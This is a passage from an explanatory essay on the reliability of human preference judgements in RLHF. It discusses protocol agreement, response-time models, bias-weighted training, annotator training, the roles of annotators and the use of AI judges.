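Comparisons and ratings name the same winner in 62% of cases, which looks bad beside the 78% for repeated comparisons. But the noisier ratings would cause some of this drop on their own. If both protocols reflected the same preference and all pairs were equally difficult, the expected agreement would be

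$$m = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{(2m_C - 1)(2m_R - 1)}$$

Here m_C is the match rate for repeated comparisons, averaged over the two kinds of repeat (77.5%), and m_R is the match rate for repeated ratings (66%). The formula gives 71%, so changing the protocol accounts for a drop of about 9 points, not 16. With 2,000 combinations of person and pair, the margin of error on that drop would be roughly 3 points, or somewhat more because verdicts by the same person are related.

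Agreement could fall below 71% even if the protocol doesn't change what people prefer, because the pairs that are hard to rate may differ from the pairs that are hard to compare. The results for accuracy and style are better evidence of such a change, because random error can't turn a 62% majority into a 42% minority. For this test, independent checkers would have to record beforehand which response is more accurate and which has the better style.

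A few additions would test for the remaining causes of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewording some of the repeated questions to detect constructed preferences. To find out whether annotators understand "helpful" differently, researchers need to ask several questions about each quality or interview the annotators. Having annotators also rate responses side by side would show how much their judgements depend on seeing both.

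The order of the tasks also matters, because once Ana has compared the two explanations of stale bread, she may remember the mistake when she later rates the friendly one alone. Half the annotators should therefore rate first, and the other half should compare first. The results from the first session can then serve as a check, since no earlier task can have affected them.

If a comparison costs 30 cents and a rating of a single response costs 15 cents, the design costs $1.20 for each person and pair, or $2,400 in total. Comparing every pair once with the same people would cost $600. A developer doesn't need to collect all its data this way, since one such study for each kind of task would show which remedies are worth paying for.

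### Using response times

A verdict shows which response someone prefers but not by how much. In the drift-diffusion model, people decide faster when their preference is stronger, so the time they take could supply the missing information. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple consequence of the model. Count a verdict for A as 1 and a verdict for B as −1. With a decision threshold of 1, the strength of the preference is

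$$v = \frac{\text{average verdict}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

and the difference in reward is 2v. Times help most when one response is much better. If the difference in reward grows from 3 to 6, A's share of the verdicts rises only from 95% to 99.8%, which is hard to detect without many judgements. The average decision time falls by almost half, from 0.60 to 0.33 in the model's units.

Sawarni and colleagues designed a training method whose learned rewards are little affected by small errors in predicting response times. It estimated rewards more accurately than training on choices alone, including in a test based on a dataset of about 500,000 images. But the researchers simulated all the choices and response times, using the same drift-diffusion model that their method assumes.

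Response times could also help when annotators have different tastes. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 4. A wins 52% of the comparisons, although the average reward favours B by 0.5. The minority, whose preferences are stronger, would decide in about half the time the majority takes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and times together can recover the average reward, even if each person judges only one pair and remains anonymous. The proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious. If Ana decides faster than Ben only because she is less cautious, the method will treat her preferences as stronger than his.

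They tested the method on simulated data and on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They wanted to estimate how much people cared, on average, about the amount and the delay. The method consistently improved on using choices alone, which already came close. It scored 0.998, compared with about 0.994 for choices alone, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match.

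Real decision times from people comparing chatbot responses have been less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues' method assumes only that an annotator's faster decisions tend to reflect stronger preferences. With simulated times, it matched ordinary training using 61% to 83% of the data. They then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared chatbot responses, and the times gave no useful signal. The workers had also answered questions about the strength of their preference and their reasons, which may have obscured how long they took to decide.

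Agreement between annotators was a more useful sign of how strong a preference was than annotators' own reports of whether it was slight or clear. Using agreement in training raised the reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 points, and the model matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. However, four people have to judge each pair. Using the self-reports raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

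Reading time is probably the main obstacle to using response times. In de Langis and colleagues' experiment, a prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words, which takes about 90 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. An extra 50 words adds 12 seconds, which could easily hide a small difference in decision time. Annotators agreed less when reading took longer, as the drift-diffusion model predicts for close pairs. But they agreed more when they went back to re-read a response, so extra time isn't always a sign of doubt. Someone who stops reading halfway will also look decisive. Recording times takes almost no effort, but the evidence so far doesn't justify giving a verdict more weight because it was fast.

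### Giving doubtful verdicts less weight

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each verdict is. The Bradley-Terry formula can multiply the difference in reward by a factor β, often called rationality, so that choices follow rewards less closely when β is low. Developers normally use the same β for every verdict. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let it vary. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a verdict reflects a cognitive bias, and then

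$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a verdict with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05.

Suppose 75 of 100 annotators choose a wrong answer, and the judge gives their verdicts a β of 0.05 and the other 25 verdicts a β of 0.95. Ordinary training would put the wrong answer ahead by 1.1, while training with the varying β would put the right answer ahead by about 2.5. This works only because the judge assesses the answer each person chose. If it gave all 100 verdicts the same low β because the question was difficult, the wrong answer would still be ahead, by more than 1.1.

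Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to cause biased answers. In one well-known problem, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and many think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly before training, 1.8% after ordinary training, and 67.6% after training with the varying β.

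The size of this improvement depends on the test. Most of the training labels were deliberately wrong, so any method that trusted them all equally would fail. The researchers also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ and to correct the judge's systematic errors. On the 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than after ordinary training. On the four types where the judge performed close to chance, the gain was at most 1 point.

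A preference for a friendly explanation is a harder case because there may be no correct answer for the judge to recognise. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when an AI model decides that people didn't mean what they chose. They defend the method for biases that psychologists have studied for decades. That defence is reasonable for the Linda problem, but it would be weaker if the judge discounted the choices of people who like long answers.

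### Training annotators and rewording the question

Developers can also try to make annotators' choices fit the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple driving game. Participants learned how the game awarded points, then chose between pairs of short routes. One formula assumes that people prefer the route that collects more points. Another assumes that they prefer the route with fewer bad decisions, even if its points come later.

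Teaching people one of these rules, with ten people in each group, made their choices fit it much better. When they moved to a different game, the training still worked for counting points but not for judging decisions. The researchers suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game tired people out. In the original game, learning to count points made people's choices fit that rule more closely, but the rewards estimated from those choices were worse than those estimated from untrained people's choices.

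Rewording the question is far cheaper, but it had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect, and another wording significantly shifted choices towards a formula it wasn't meant to favour. These groups had only nine or ten people each, so the small samples could explain the failures.

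In the game, the researchers had told everyone how many points each event was worth, so they could check that training changed only how people expressed a known goal. Chatbot responses, such as explanations of stale bread, have no such point values. If training makes Ana choose accurate responses more often, she may be expressing her own view better or adopting the developer's.

### When an inconsistency is an error

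Whether Ana should adopt the developer's view depends on why the developer is asking her. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about a fact or about what the public thinks, or have the authority to decide how a model should behave. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer the friendly explanation that contains a mistake.

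| Role of annotators | What the 70 votes mean | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a designer who puts accuracy first | 70 errors | Overrule them and improve the training |
| Evidence about why bread goes stale | 70 people missed the mistake | Ask people who know the subject |
| Evidence about public taste | 70% of this group prefer the response | Check that the group is representative, and keep the percentage |
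| Authority to decide | A vote of 70 to 30 | Follow it, if the group and the voting rule are fair |

Developers have given annotators different roles, sometimes within one project. According to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early chat model, "to our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. A filter like OpenAI's makes sense if annotators stand in for the designers, but not if they represent the public, because it removes people who disagree with the designers.

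The roles also affect how to treat someone who contradicts herself. Suppose Ana picks A in March and B in April because she has come to value warmth. If her role is to apply a fixed guideline, the developer should treat one verdict as a mistake. If she is there to represent the public, she has changed her mind, and her later answer could replace the earlier one. Her role also matters when a rating conflicts with a comparison. A designer who wants her to apply a guideline can decide in advance which protocol better reflects it, but if she represents the public, the choice of protocol needs its own justification because it may decide the vote.

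Some inconsistencies are errors whether the developer treats judgements as evidence or as decisions. A verdict shouldn't depend on which side of the screen a response appears on, and a random click is neither evidence nor a decision. Developers can therefore safely use random order, attention checks and hidden repeats whatever their purpose. Discounting "biased" verdicts, standardising scores and dropping people who disagree are not safe for every purpose, because each can remove an answer that the developer had reason to keep.

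Coyne recommends separate procedures for different qualities. Experts would judge medication doses, a sample of the public would judge what is offensive, and the company would decide on tone. A representative group would decide political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on a disputed election. This requires more annotation and training, and the developer still has to combine the results. The bread example needs both a judgement of fact and a judgement of tone, and somebody must decide how to weigh them against each other. Coyne accepts that this leaves the same question open, since the weights could be set by designers, by a public vote or on the basis of evidence.

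Recruiting a representative group doesn't solve the problem of missing preferences. If its members have no preference between two greetings, combining their answers will still produce a winner. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

An easy first step is to write clearer instructions. Coyne points out that OpenAI asked annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard, and suggests that this vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree. Annotators can tell which standard to apply when the question is "Which best fits company policy?" or "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?"

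### Whether AI judges avoid the problem

AI judges make several of these remedies easier to apply. They don't get tired, they don't remember earlier pairs if each one starts a new conversation, and a developer can run every comparison in both orders. Coyne cites studies in which training on AI feedback worked as well as or better than training on human feedback.

Showing a pair in both orders removes only the effect of order. Horter and colleagues did this with their smaller judge and averaged the results. After calibration, it picked out the more biased answer 82% of the time overall, but was close to guessing on four types of bias. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, scored 98% on a set of 205 questions that were easier to check. Better models may therefore recognise more textbook biases, but they can still share a preference that nobody has thought to test for, such as the one for assertive prose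 that Tripathi and colleagues found.

Asking an AI judge for repeated verdicts is also less informative than asking more people, because the judge's errors tend to go in the same direction. If the errors in 100 verdicts have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, their average is only about as precise as the average of five independent verdicts. People's errors can be correlated too, for example when everyone uses the same form, but people differ in their habits and knowledge.

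How much this matters again depends on the judge's role. If the judge is extending the designers' judgement, its consistency is an advantage, provided the designers check that it applies their guidelines correctly. If it is estimating what the public finds offensive, the developer needs answers from real people to check its estimates against. On Coyne's account, authority comes from being a representative part of the public, which an AI judge is not.

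Some developers therefore ask people for principles instead of judgements of individual responses. In Constitutional AI, the designers write the principles and a model uses them to judge responses. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, the principles come from a group outside the company, chosen to be representative. People no longer have to compare thousands of pairs of responses, but they can still disagree about the principles or change their answers when the wording changes. The model also has to interpret the principles they agree on, because one such as "be accurate and kind" doesn't determine which explanation of why bread goes stale it should prefer.
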